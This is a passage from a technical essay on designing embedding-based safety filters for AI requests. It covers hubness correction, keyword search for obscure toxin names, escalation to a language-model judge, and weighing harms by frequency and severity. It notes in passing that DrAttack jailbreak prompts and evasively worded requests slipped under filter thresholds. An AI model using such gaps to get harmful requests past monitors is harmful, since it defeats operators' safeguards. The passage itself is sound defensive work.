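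where β controls the strength of the adjustment. An item similar to many queries in the bank has a large denominator and drops in the ranking. Suppose a harmless hub has a similarity of 0.80 to a request and 0.70 to every query in the bank, and a harmful entry has 0.75 and 0.40. The harmful entry now ranks first, because it exceeds its usual similarity by 0.35 and the hub exceeds its own by only 0.10.

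The method needs no retraining, and it improved searches for videos, images and sounds. However, earlier versions did worse than no adjustment when the bank did not cover the stored items well. Bogolin and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the scores only when the bank's queries also tend to retrieve the query's closest item. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, add a second bank, made up of sample items, to narrow the mismatch.

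Pan and colleagues also show that such methods push towards retrieving every item equally often. This is an odd goal for a safety filter, because an entry about nerve agents should rarely be retrieved. A bank of ordinary traffic contains almost no requests similar to that entry, so the adjustment would raise the entry's score for every user and probably cause false alarms. The operator would also have to set all thresholds again.

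Hub reduction is easy to try because the software by Feldbauer and colleagues adds it to a standard nearest-neighbour vote with one extra setting. The exact methods compare all pairs of entries, about 800 million for a library of 40,000, but faster approximations exist. Madhu and colleagues reduced the skewness of retrieval counts to a quarter by combining word vectors differently, but using their method would mean replacing the embedding model.

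Keyword search is the more promising correction for rare names. An embedding model may place an unfamiliar toxin among general questions about medicine, while a keyword search finds the one entry that contains its name. In tests on obscure names, keyword search roughly matched even the newest embedding models, but those tests used factual questions, and harmful requests are often worded to avoid telltale terms. Keyword search also misses misspellings and paraphrases, and it matches every news story that mentions the toxin. It is therefore best used to add a few entries to the list that a judge reads, not to block requests by itself.

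### A slower judge for unusual requests

A fast filter can pass doubtful requests on to a language-model judge, though choosing which ones to pass on is difficult. If 2% of requests go to a judge that takes 255 milliseconds, the time Ahmed and colleagues give for Meta's Llama Guard 2, the average delay grows by only about 5 milliseconds.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend escalating requests whose scores are close to the threshold, though they did not test this. That rule would have missed all the DrAttack prompts, which scored below 0.07 against a threshold of 0.25. Escalating requests that are far from every stored example is a better rule for new harms, and Xiaohongshu does something similar by sending unmatched posts to reviewers. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes triggering a fallback when small changes to a request change its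 nearest neighbours.

None of these rules would select a harmful request whose embedding is surrounded by those of harmless requests, such as the order to delete the only backup. The operator can cover that case only by also sending the judge a random sample of requests.

### Frequency and severity

One could object that rare harms deserve less attention simply because they are rare. Between two equally serious harms, this is right, and an operator should fix the common one first. But harms differ enormously in severity. If *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of requests of kind *k*, *s<sub>k</sub>* the severity of each and *r<sub>k</sub>* the filter's recall, the total harm that gets through is

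$$L = \sum_k n_k\, s_k\, (1 - r_k)$$

Here is a hypothetical month.

| Kind | Requests | Severity | Recall | Harm let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty scam | 10,000 | 1 | 96% | 400 |
| Obscure toxin | 2 | 1,000 | 40% | 1,200 |

The toxin comes first if one such request is more than 333 times as bad as a scam. People will disagree about how much worse it is, and for most rare kinds of request the ratio will be far too low to change the order. Pal and colleagues propose a similar weighting for coverage, counting each thinly covered kind in proportion to its risk. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm in such calculations if an event too unlikely to appear in any sample could do unlimited damage.

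Frequency can also change. If an attacker finds that requests about one toxin get through, they can repeat them and tell others, and two requests a month may become hundreds. But some rare and severe harms, such as nerve agents, are already among those that language-model judges detect best, so extra work is most justified for severe harms that are also obscure.

### The price of a lower threshold

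Catching more rare harms usually means flagging more harmless requests. On 10 million harmless requests a month, raising the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points adds 10,000 flags, which take 167 hours to review at a minute each. If lowering the threshold catches one more toxin request a month, and that request is 1,000 times as severe as a petty scam, the change is worthwhile only if a false flag does less than a tenth as much harm as a petty scam.

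A threshold that applies only near the toxin entries flags far fewer additional harmless requests. Suppose 1% of harmless requests, or 100,000, have one of those entries as their closest harmful match. The share flagged among them would probably rise by more than 0.1 points, since many would be about poisons. Even a two-point rise would add only 2,000 flags instead of 10,000. If a slower judge then cleared 95% of these, the filter would wrongly block 100 more requests a month. Most would come from people who study or treat poisoning, so the operator should check how often the filter blocks this group.
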